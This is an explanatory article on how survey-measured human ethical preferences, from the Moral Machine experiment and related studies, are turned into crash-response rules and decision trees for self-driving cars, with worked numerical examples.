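# Encoding human ethical preferences into autonomous vehicle crash decisions

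## What does a car have to decide in an unavoidable crash?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car. Waymo, an American company, runs driverless taxis in cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco. Occasionally such a car cannot avoid hitting something, and the manoeuvre its software chooses affects who gets hurt. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have argued since about 2014 about how the software should choose. Some researchers ask ordinary people whom they would spare and turn the answers into a rule that software can follow.

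A car "decides" what to do in an unavoidable crash only in the sense that its software computes a path from sensor readings. By writing code or training a model, engineers determined beforehand how it does this.

### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

Engineers have traditionally split driving into a chain of modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Cameras capture colour and texture, a laser scanner (lidar) measures distance, and radar measures speed. Perception software finds an object in these data, classifies it as a pedestrian, and estimates its position and velocity. Prediction software forecasts where the pedestrian will go over the next several seconds (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). The planner generates a safe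 and comfortable path, and the control software turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

A *crash-response rule* selects a car's manoeuvre when every available manoeuvre risks a collision. In the modular design, it belongs in the planner. Normally the planner can discard the paths that end in a collision and choose among the rest. If none remain, it uses the rule to rank the discarded paths. The rule can only use what the earlier modules pass along. Kapse notes that an object detector typically outputs a box around the object and a class label, and drops the surrounding scene. A rule that treats children differently, or people who cross on red, would need an age estimate and some way of matching each pedestrian to a traffic signal.

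Newer end-to-end systems have no such obvious place for a written rule, because one neural network maps sensor input directly to driving commands. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Human preferences could still enter through training. Developers first train the network to imitate good human drivers, then refine it with reward signals for outcomes such as wider safety margins, and a reward could in principle reflect whom people want to spare. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a mixed design, in which a learned model generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. That layer could also run a written rule. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying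 on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo competes with companies that build such systems, so it has an interest in that view.

Somebody has to specify what counts as a good outcome, whatever the car's design. Roff makes this point in Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, which treats planning as a mathematical problem of choosing actions with incomplete information about the world. On that account, the moral questions are about the objectives that engineers wrote into the system, and they apply to every trip, whether or not there is a crash.

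### Goodall's argument

In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) framed the problem early on with three claims: automated cars will almost certainly crash, some of the choices before a crash have a moral component, and there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software.

Goodall argues that even a car with nearly perfect sensors and software can face an unavoidable crash, so better engineering will not eliminate the issue. The argument uses a concept from robotics called an inevitable collision state, a position from which every future path ends in a collision. A car waiting at a traffic light with vehicles on all sides is in that state when a distracted truck driver bears down on it from behind. Better software in the car cannot help because the truck driver is the source of the danger.

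This has proved true. In 2013 Google's test cars had covered about 435,000 miles, with human drivers supervising. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company counts 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Its cars were still in seven crashes that injured pedestrians and nine that injured cyclists. One crash closely resembled Goodall's traffic-light case. In June 2026 a speeding SUV rear-ended a Waymo stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, according to the company's report to the US road-safety regulator, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In Dallas that August, a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit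 by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported. These cases don't show how often the software had a real choice between victims, and the Scottsdale report describes no alternative that the car could have taken.

There is rarely time to hand control back to a human before a crash. American road-design guidance that Goodall cites allows a driver 200 to 400 metres to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds. So the software stays in control, following logic that someone wrote months or years earlier.

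Goodall shows the moral component with a bridge. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, a certain and severe crash involving one vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash involving two. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back and causes a severe two-vehicle crash if, as is likelier, it doesn't. A simple way to compare the paths is to score each one by its expected severity:

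$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one path, P(x | X) is the probability of outcome x if the car takes that path, and s(x) measures how bad that outcome is. The software picks the path with the lowest total.

Some invented numbers show how the car's decision depends on a moral judgment. Suppose a severe crash counts 10 points for each vehicle in it, a moderate crash counts 6, and the bus has an 80% probability of failing to swing back. Leaving the bridge scores 10, the head-on crash 12, and squeezing past 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the car drives off the bridge. If a moderate crash counts 4 points per vehicle instead, the head-on crash drops to 8, and the car hits the bus. The decision changes only because somebody has revised how bad a moderate injury is relative to a severe one, which no sensor can measure. Goodall calls the probabilities the technically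 hardest part of the formula and the severity function the morally hardest.

Goodall considers three ways to encode morals in a car's software and finds problems with each. The first is to write rules, which computers apply literally. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, so a car that obeyed it could never brake hard, because hard braking causes whiplash. Engineers could keep adding exceptions, but new roads and freak accidents would keep producing cases they hadn't covered. The second is to minimise total damage, which is a clear goal but can lead to unfair choices. If the car had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would choose the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to survive, and so punish him for taking care. The third is to have the software learn from human examples, so that nobody has to write morals down. But a model trained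 on how people really drive might copy the driver who shoves a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and engineers cannot easily work out why a neural network produced a particular output.

Goodall still thought the job worth starting, and proposed doing it in three stages. The first was a set of rules that most people accept: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, vulnerable road users get protection first, and the car brakes and evades when the other rules don't determine what to do. Later, a neural network trained on human scores for real and simulated crashes would handle cases the rules didn't cover, with the rules still limiting its choices. Finally, software would explain the network's choices in ordinary language. Most crash-response rules that researchers have since built from people's preferences resemble some part of this plan.

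### Trolleys, tunnels and programming in advance

Philosophers discussed such cases long before cars could drive themselves. In Philippa Foot's version, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may steer onto the other track, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The *trolley problem*, strictly speaking, is the puzzle of why these judgements differ when the numbers are the same. Foot's answer was that the driver must choose between killing one and killing five, while the surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die.

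*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines such a case as a choice between two actions with known consequences, where each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties and neither satisfies everyone's interests. The best-known example written for cars is the *tunnel problem*, from the philosopher Jason Millar's *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014). You are riding in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road when a child falls in front of a tunnel entrance. The car can either go straight on and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. *My autonomous car, my safety* reports a Robohub reader poll in which 64% chose going straight on and 36% chose swerving.

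Millar cared less about that split than about who should have the authority to decide. For the passenger this is an end-of-life decision, and doctors do not normally impose such decisions on patients. Millar concluded that designers should, where practical, let the people in the car choose the outcome in advance. Crisp observes on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that an emergency override would be no substitute, because there may be no time to use it.

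A trolley driver decides once, in a panic, about the situation in view, whereas engineers program a car's choice beforehand. They have months to reflect but no particular situation in view, and the same code will run in every car they sell. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, count this among three differences between the trolley problem and programming a car for crashes. The other two are that trolley cases set aside legal and moral responsibility and stipulate outcomes that a real car could only estimate. Fault also matters, because the people on the trolley tracks are equally innocent, but in traffic one person's recklessness may have created the danger. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, credits this point to Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen.

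Engineers can't avoid the choice by leaving it out of the code. Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable crash, and that if no explicit rule determines how, the general driving software will do so implicitly.

Some philosophers doubt that such choices will ever arise. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to choose could usually avoid the dilemma, and that a car moving too fast to avoid it would lack the control to choose. Rebecca Davnall argues that for a car in working order, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Keeling replies that trolley cases can be useful without being realistic because they isolate which properties of an action matter morally, just as the ideal gas law is useful although no gas is ideal. That seems right, but the defence is narrower than it first appears.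 Keeling concedes that the critics are right about anyone who feeds trolley cases into an algorithm and installs the result in a car, because the algorithm would assume knowledge that the car lacks and would follow explicit rules, whereas the driving software is a learned network. A separate checking layer like Waymo's might ease the problem with explicit rules, but it would not supply the missing knowledge.

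### A running example

One example can illustrate the terms that the research uses. A self-driving car's brakes have failed, but it can still steer into either of two lanes. Two elderly people are crossing lane A against a red light, and one child is crossing lane B on a green light. Anyone the car hits will die.

| | Lane A | Lane B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2 | 1 |
| Age | Elderly | Child |
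| Pedestrian signal | Red | Green |

The case includes failed brakes to rule out Davnall's answer. The failure also makes the case rarer than Goodall's, which needed no malfunction.

This is a *dilemma scenario*, a described situation in which each option harms someone or something and one must be chosen. Each row of the table is a *feature*, a recorded property of the scenario. Researchers choose which features to record, and this table leaves out which lane the car was already in. Anyone who thinks that swerving into a person is worse than failing to swerve away would want that row added.

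A respondent who says the car should spare the child is giving a *stated preference*, which is what a person says should happen in a described case rather than what they do in a real one. Crash-response rules for the example are easy to write. "Hit as few people as possible" sends the car into lane B, while "spare whoever is crossing legally" and "spare the youngest" both send it into lane A.

The hard part is the *scenario space*, the set of all situations a crash-response rule might have to handle. Suppose we use only the three features in the table, and each lane has one to five people, all in the same one of three age groups and facing the same one of two signals. Each lane then has 30 possible descriptions, and the two lanes together have 900 combinations. No respondent will answer all of them, and an answer about a choice between two pensioners and a child doesn't settle what the car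 should do about four pensioners and a child. Real roads add speed, passengers, weather and doubt about what the sensors have detected, and Nebot and Berrio Perez call the space of driving scenarios effectively unbounded. Anyone who builds a rule from stated preferences therefore has to extend a limited set of answers to cases nobody was asked about.

### Describing and prescribing

A survey might find that most respondents would spare the child. Concluding from this that the car should spare the child requires a further premise about what ought to happen, for instance that cars should do what most people want.

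Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, gives reasons to doubt that premise. Most people have little experience of self-driving cars and may change their minds once they have more. Surveys also record which option people pick without asking them to justify it, and an ethical argument needs the justification. Keeling agrees that a rule for cars needs broad public acceptance but denies that this is enough, since the public could agree on an immoral principle. The Moral Machine team, which ran a huge online survey of such dilemmas, stresses the practical risk that citizens who reject the rule may also refuse the cars and lose any safety benefit.

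Both sides can agree that people's preferences are worth measuring and still disagree about how much those preferences should govern a car's decisions. If a rule reproduces 90% of respondents' answers, it describes their preferences well, but that doesn't settle whether a car should follow it.

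## How have people's priorities been measured?

Researchers have mostly measured people's priorities with online questionnaires, though a few groups have had volunteers drive a virtual car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six surveys between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). They paid American residents 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

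In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second group of 451 people, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose towards 76% as the number of pedestrians saved increased.

In Bonnefon's third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car with someone else, in some versions a family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which put the same kind of question to language models, gives a version in which you and a relative are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear, and the car can either hit them or plunge into the river with both of you inside. Bonnefon's respondents still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not when a relative was on board. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to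 buy each kind of car, the median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths.

A fourth survey, of 267 people, found the same gap using a different method. Respondents divided 100 points among several crash-response rules. A rule that killed the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a rule for other people's cars, but only 33 as a rule for a car they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each has a reason to ride in a car that doesn't.

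A law requiring cars to minimise deaths could in principle close the gap, but respondents disliked that too. In the last survey (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by keeping people in ordinary cars for longer. That conclusion relies on people's guesses about whether they would buy a product that was not yet on sale, and the researchers warned that the gap might not last. They also did not ask about hailing a driverless taxi, which is how Waymo's passengers ride.

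### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon's surveys varied only a feature or two at a time. Varying a dozen at once produces millions of possible dilemmas, far too many for an ordinary survey. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan therefore joined Edmond Awad and others in building the Moral Machine, a website that presented dilemmas as a kind of game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 39.61 million decisions the site collected between June 2016 and December 2017 from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

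In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes suddenly fail. Two pictures show what happens if the car stays on course and if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. In each outcome, one group of one to five characters is certain to die and the other is certain to survive. The site draws the characters from a set of 20, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a homeless person, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

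Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six features of the characters, two dilemmas for each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth was completely random. The site also randomised three features of the situation: which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one of the groups was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine features give about 26 million possible scenarios, not counting the completely random dilemmas.

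The Moral Machine designed the dilemmas for each feature to isolate that feature. In an age dilemma, it matched every younger character with an older one of the same sex, so both groups were the same size. In a number dilemma, the two groups were identical except that one had extra members. The running example, with one child in one lane and two elderly people in the other, varies both age and number, so it could have come up only as the random dilemma. The Moral Machine therefore has much less direct evidence on how people trade age against numbers than one might assume from its total of 39.61 million decisions.

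### From clicks to an AMCE

Awad and colleagues analysed the clicks with conjoint analysis, a method for surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. Its main product is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), the average change in the probability that an option is chosen when one feature changes and the others vary at random. For age it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_{t} \big(E[Y \mid \text{younger}, t] - E[Y \mid \text{older}, t]\big)\,P(t)$$

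where Y is 1 if the respondent spares the group and 0 if not, t is one combination of the other features, and P(t) is the weight of that combination.

Suppose that only age and the pedestrian signal vary, and that respondents have judged 400 dilemmas. One group always has a green light and the other a red one. These are invented numbers:

| | Younger group on green | Younger group on red |
|---|---|---|
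| Dilemmas | 200 | 200 |
| Younger group spared | 180 (90%) | 118 (59%) |
| Older group spared | 20 (10%) | 82 (41%) |
| Difference | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Each column has a weight of one half, so the AMCE is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.49, which is also the figure Awad and colleagues found for age. In the invented data, though, no dilemma has a difference of 0.49. The average doesn't show that respondents strongly favour the young when the young obey the signal and only mildly when they don't.

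The pooled result also depends on how often each kind of dilemma is shown. If the site had shown the first kind 300 times and the second kind 100 times, pooling all the answers would give 0.645, although nobody's preferences had changed. The real site showed crossings without signals more often than crossings with them, and Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this.

An AMCE is easier to understand as a share of decisions. The two groups always differ on the feature being measured, so if respondents spare the younger group with probability p, they spare the older one with probability 1 − p, and the AMCE is the difference, 2p − 1. An AMCE of 0.49 means that respondents spared the younger group in about 75% of cases, and an AMCE of zero means that they spared both groups equally often.

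### What the respondents chose

All nine effects pointed in a consistent direction worldwide. The table lists them from strongest to weakest, with the range of values across the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. The ranges are approximate because they come from the axes of a chart.

| Respondents favoured | AMCE by country | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
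| More characters over fewer | 0.37 to 0.6 | 69% to 80% |
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Legal crossers over illegal | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

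The worldwide figure for staying on course is 0.06, so respondents cared very little whether the car had to swerve to spare someone. The published figure for "higher status" compares only business executives with homeless people.

Awad and colleagues also compared each character with an ordinary adult. Respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone man or woman, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They were less likely to spare criminals than dogs, but more likely to spare criminals than cats.

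The ranking of the nine features depends partly on which dilemmas the site showed. *ConjointNet* (2025), which fits a neural network to the same data, points out that the Moral Machine lacked the full randomisation that conjoint analysis requires. Some of the restrictions are harmless. For example, Awad and colleagues compared passengers with pedestrians only where there was no signal, because a passenger cannot cross on red. The restriction on age matters more, because the age dilemmas in the main analysis always set a younger group against an older one. A choice between two groups of the same age can't reveal a preference about age, so adding an equal number of such choices would halve the age effect, to about 0.25. According to the supplement to the Moral Machine paper, which gives the same result for age, the effects of species, gender, fitness and status would halve too, the effect of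 numbers would not change, and the effect of crossing legally would grow. Age would then probably rank below legality.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster is mainly Latin America, plus France and some territories it has governed. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more strongly than other respondents did, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

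These clusters are based on standardised scores, which measure how far each country is from the average and can make modest differences look like opposite values. In the clearest case, Japan came last of 117 countries for sparing the larger number of people, while France came fourth, according to Prospect magazine. But *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports an AMCE of 0.374 for Japan on this feature, which means Japanese respondents still spared the larger group about 69% of the time.

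Respondents from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally. Those from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people. Countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to give answers closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Differences between individuals mattered less. Among the 492,921 respondents who filled in a demographic survey, no split by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. For instance, both men and women favoured sparing women, though men did so less strongly.

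### Who answered

These 2.3 million people chose to visit the site and were not sampled by researchers. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so the worldwide averages mainly reflect the countries with the most respondents, such as the United States, Russia and Germany.

Awad and colleagues tested how much the sample's makeup affected the results for the United States. They reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, and only the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. They also argue that the sensible correlations between countries suggest the data are good. The reweighting is better evidence, but it relies on the assumption that people who play the Moral Machine think like demographically similar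 people who don't, which the researchers accept may be false. The correlations show that the answers aren't noise, but a sample with the same bias in every country could also produce them.

Several later studies treat the 2018 results as a benchmark for machines. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, generates 10,000 dilemmas with the same nine features, presents them to language models and measures how far each model's AMCEs are from the human ones. This doesn't test whether the human figures hold up. Two psychologists who doubted what those figures meant ran a better test, which is described after the driving experiments below.

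### At the wheel of a virtual car

Visitors to the Moral Machine view the scene from above with no time limit, whereas a driver sees the road through a windscreen and has only seconds to decide. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, lists driving among the fields suited to virtual reality for this reason.

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) used headsets to put 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, in a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles emerged from the fog in both lanes, or sometimes in only one, and the driver chose a lane with the arrow keys. The 17 obstacles included inanimate objects, animals (such as a dog, a goat and a deer), individual people, and groups of people. Each driver faced nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

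The researchers used trials with one empty lane to measure error, since nobody means to hit a person when the other lane is clear. Drivers hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to choose and in 12% when they had one. A real driver's split-second swerve may therefore be a mistake rather than a sign of what that driver values. Sütfeld and colleagues see these errors as a reason to settle such decisions in advance and leave them to software.

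They then tried to predict the choices by giving every obstacle one number, its "value of life". The probability of sparing one obstacle over another depends on the difference between their values, apart from small adjustments for the lanes. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the predicted chance of sparing the boy is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.76-2.12)}} \approx 0.655$$

or 65.5%. This model correctly predicted 91.6% of the four-second choices when the researchers tested it on data they had held back. A cruder model, with one value for each category (empty lane, object, animal, human and group), predicted 91.2%.

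The experiment shows that a simple ranking of objects, animals and people explains most choices when the obstacles are that different. It was too small to show that age doesn't matter to drivers, because its 909 four-second trials were spread over 153 possible pairings, or about six per pairing, and most pairings did not set one person against another.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, looked more closely at choices between people. They used a similar set-up with four seconds to decide, and analysed 189 drivers. When one adult stood in one lane and a group stood in the other, only 7 drivers hit the group if it had two or six people, and 12 did if it had four. Drivers also tended to spare children over adults and adults over the elderly. They still favoured the child over a kneeling adult of the same height,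 whom the researchers added in case height had influenced the drivers' choices.

In one set of trials, most drivers mounted the pavement and hit one person to avoid hitting two or more on the road. They did so more consistently when there were at least three people on the road. In another set, the driver could save a group only by going over a cliff. About half went over the cliff even for the smallest groups, and drivers did so consistently for groups of five or more.

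Drivers risk no harm by going over a virtual cliff, so this result may only appear to show stronger support for self-sacrifice than Bonnefon's buyers gave. Some drivers also told the researchers that they had hit the group on purpose because they thought a car at 36 km/h would injure people at worst, while the fall would kill the driver. Their choices are weak evidence of how they would weigh one death against several.

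The way a moral dilemma is presented can change people's answers. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 10% of people would push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley when they read about the case, and up to 70% did so in virtual reality. In *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019), Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues tested whether presentation also affects answers to traffic dilemmas. They presented dilemmas as text and as realistic scenes, on screens and in headsets, and with more or less time, to 85 people in one study and 93 in another. In every version, participants saved children about 90% of the time, elderly people about 10% and women and girls about 60%. The only clear difference was in the second study, where realistic scenes raised the value participants placed on elderly people, but not enough to change the order. The researchers suggest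 that traffic dilemmas are less sensitive to presentation because they don't usually make people choose between following a rule such as "do not kill" and saving more lives.

The participants in this comparison were mostly young people at one German university, so we can't tell from it how presentation might affect other people. Every version also made them hit one of two obstacles.

### Letting people refuse to choose

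The Moral Machine imposed the same restriction. Visitors could not choose to have the car ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this makes people seem more in favour of unequal treatment than they are. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly matched to each population by age, sex and ethnicity. Half had to choose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

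When participants had to choose whom to save, their preferences went in the same direction as the Moral Machine's results, which makes the study a useful replication with a better sample. In that format, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

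The 87.7% is surprisingly high, given that Moral Machine respondents spared women at most about 65% of the time in any country. Bigman and Gray asked about sex on its own, as a general policy, so respondents had no other information to base a choice on. Many of them probably used sex only to break a tie and would rather have favored neither.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the first two options said "kill" while the third said "treat equally", which sounds pleasant and mentions no deaths. They argued that it could as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities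 still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues replied that the wording clearly mattered, because support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The new wording did change people's answers, but not enough to overturn the majorities on sex, fitness or status.

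Second, they argue that the Moral Machine did let respondents express a preference for equal treatment, though indirectly. Anyone who thought age was irrelevant could ignore it and decide on the other features. If everyone had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

They also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set for each of the nine features after their 13 dilemmas, with the midpoint meaning no preference. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was the midpoint for sex, fitness, swerving and passengers versus pedestrians, all of which had shown weak effects in the dilemmas. For species, numbers, age and legality, the settings leaned clearly to one side, and the most common one was not the midpoint. Status was the exception, because people had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment when they could say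 so directly.

Under both methods, people don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or status, and they do want cars to save more lives. The results differ on age. The slider data come from far more people, but they were volunteers who had just made 13 forced choices, and each slider started at a position estimated from those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that users had moved. This supports their result, but the starting point can still influence where people move a slider. Bigman and Gray had a better sample, but their question was more loaded. Neither result settles whether the public wants cars to favour children.

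People may also judge a general policy differently once they see what it does. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 993 people chose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on the structure of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. Most respondents (89.9%) chose the first car. Bigman and Gray also count obeying the law as a personal feature, so in the running example the first car could hit the child, who is crossing legally. They did not ask respondents about a case like that.

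## How does a ranking become a decision tree?

The surveys yield a list of priorities, such as humans over pets, more people over fewer, and younger over older. A car can't follow the list as it stands, because the list doesn't specify what to do when two priorities conflict, as number and age do in the running example. A *decision tree* resolves such conflicts with a branching sequence of questions about features. The software starts at the first question and follows the branch that matches each answer until it reaches a decision, such as "brake" or "steer into lane A". Designers can write the tree themselves, attach points from a survey to its branches, or have a program learn the questions from cases that people have judged.

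### Trees written by hand

*Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (Bendel, 2016) sets out a procedure for writing such trees. The designer picks one task for the machine, states its moral goal and lists the actions available to it, then writes the yes-or-no questions that lead to those actions. The machine must be able to answer every question using its sensors, and the designer attaches notes stating the assumptions behind each question. Notes on morality are compulsory, while others may cover cost or safe operation. Bendel suggests 10 to 20 questions, which still fit on a screen, and a final check for loops and dead ends.

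The worked example is a car that brakes for people and some animals. It checks for an object less than 40 metres ahead in its lane, a distance that Bendel would replace with a formula based on speed. If the object is a person, the car makes an emergency stop. If it is an animal, the car checks its size and species. The car brakes for larger animals and gives rare ones special consideration, but it ignores insects and molluscs, because a car that stopped for insects would hardly move in summer. It also brakes for large inanimate objects, which could damage the car and endanger its passengers. A nail could also do damage, but Bendel leaves such cases out to keep the tree manageable.

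This tree contains no choices between people. Bendel thinks a choice between the well-being of different people will almost always be a moral dilemma, and so limits the car to a task where a few simple rules are enough. The limit makes the tree easy to defend, but it means the tree doesn't cover the running example, where the brakes have failed and there are people in both lanes.

Bendel acknowledges other weaknesses. A consistent tree can still produce wrong decisions, and the engineer who writes it may have only a layman's grasp of ethics. Questions about size and rarity also leave out people's feelings, since many would rather run over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten. The tree also doesn't specify what happens if its decision conflicts with that of the module that drives the car.

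Balázs Németh, a control engineer in Budapest, wrote a rule for the harder case in which every route hurts someone. In *Route selection method with ethical considerations for automated vehicles under critical situations* (Németh, 2022), the software first estimates the danger of each route:

$$P = P_c \cdot P_f$$

P_c is the probability of a collision, and P_f is the risk that the collision causes serious or fatal injury. The software discards every route that leads to such an injury and takes the least dangerous of the others. If every route leads to such an injury, it discards only those that would bring new people into danger and picks at random from the rest.

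In Németh's example, a car at 90 km/h cannot stop for a pedestrian who has suddenly crossed its path. Going straight carries an 80% risk for the pedestrian, and swerving right into a tree carries a 75% risk for the passengers. Swerving left into an oncoming car travelling at 120 km/h carries a 90% risk. All three routes are too dangerous, so the software rules out swerving left because that would endanger people who were not yet involved. It then chooses between the pedestrian and the tree with equal probability. That gives the pedestrian a 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 60% chance of survival and the passengers 100 − 0.5 × 75 = 62.5%. A car that always protected its passengers would give them 100% and the pedestrian 20%. If the oncoming car is travelling at only 40 km/h, hitting it is much less dangerous, and the software swerves left.

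Németh defends the lottery on religious grounds, citing biblical cases of casting lots, and excludes all personal characteristics from the decision. Many people would welcome that exclusion, judging by Bigman and Gray's surveys. But the lottery also ignores how many people are at risk. The odds would still be even with four passengers in the car, although the same respondents wanted cars to save more lives.

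*Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* (Németh, 2023) describes a later design without a lottery. It treats every road user as an obstacle to avoid, whoever they are, and forbids the car to mount the pavement. If the software finds no safe path, the car brakes as hard as it can and holds its direction, so that other people can predict its movement and protect themselves. In the running example, this car would stay in its lane.

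Németh also objects to an earlier decision-tree method by Islam and colleagues because it needs principles set in advance, and these represent the values of whoever designs the controller. The same is true of Németh's own rules, which come from Protestant ethics, and of Bendel's exemption for insects. Surveys are one way to take the priorities from a wider group of people.

### Points from the Moral Machine

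Ibrahim, Mansy and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicting Moral Codes for Self-Driving Cars*, built a tree from the Moral Machine's results. They split each of its nine preferences into a favoured side and an unfavoured side, such as "young" and "elderly", which gave 18 priorities. Each priority gets a score:

$$\text{score} = n\,d\,\big(1 - (\Delta P_{\max} - \Delta P)\big) + k$$

ΔP is the AMCE, and ΔP_max is the largest of the nine. ΔP is negative for an unfavoured side. In the formula, n is the number of rules, d is a scaling factor, and k is an offset that keeps the scores above zero. The paper prints the scores for three of the nine pairs and shows the rest in a bar chart.

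| Question | Favoured side | Unfavoured side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many? | More: 32 | Fewer: 1 | 31 |
| Which species? | Human: 31 | Pet: 2 | 29 |
| How old? | Young: 29 | Elderly: 4 | 25 |

The software takes each lane through the tree and adds the points that it collects along the way. The car spares the lane with the higher total. In the running example, the questions about number and age give:

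| | Lane A (two elderly people, red light) | Lane B (one child, green light) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 32 | 1 |
| Age | 4 | 29 |
| Total so far | 36 | 30 |

The elderly pair leads by 6 points. If the next question is about the pedestrian signal, the child gets the "lawful" score and the pair gets the "unlawful" one. The child therefore wins only if the "lawful" score is more than 6 points higher than the "unlawful" score.

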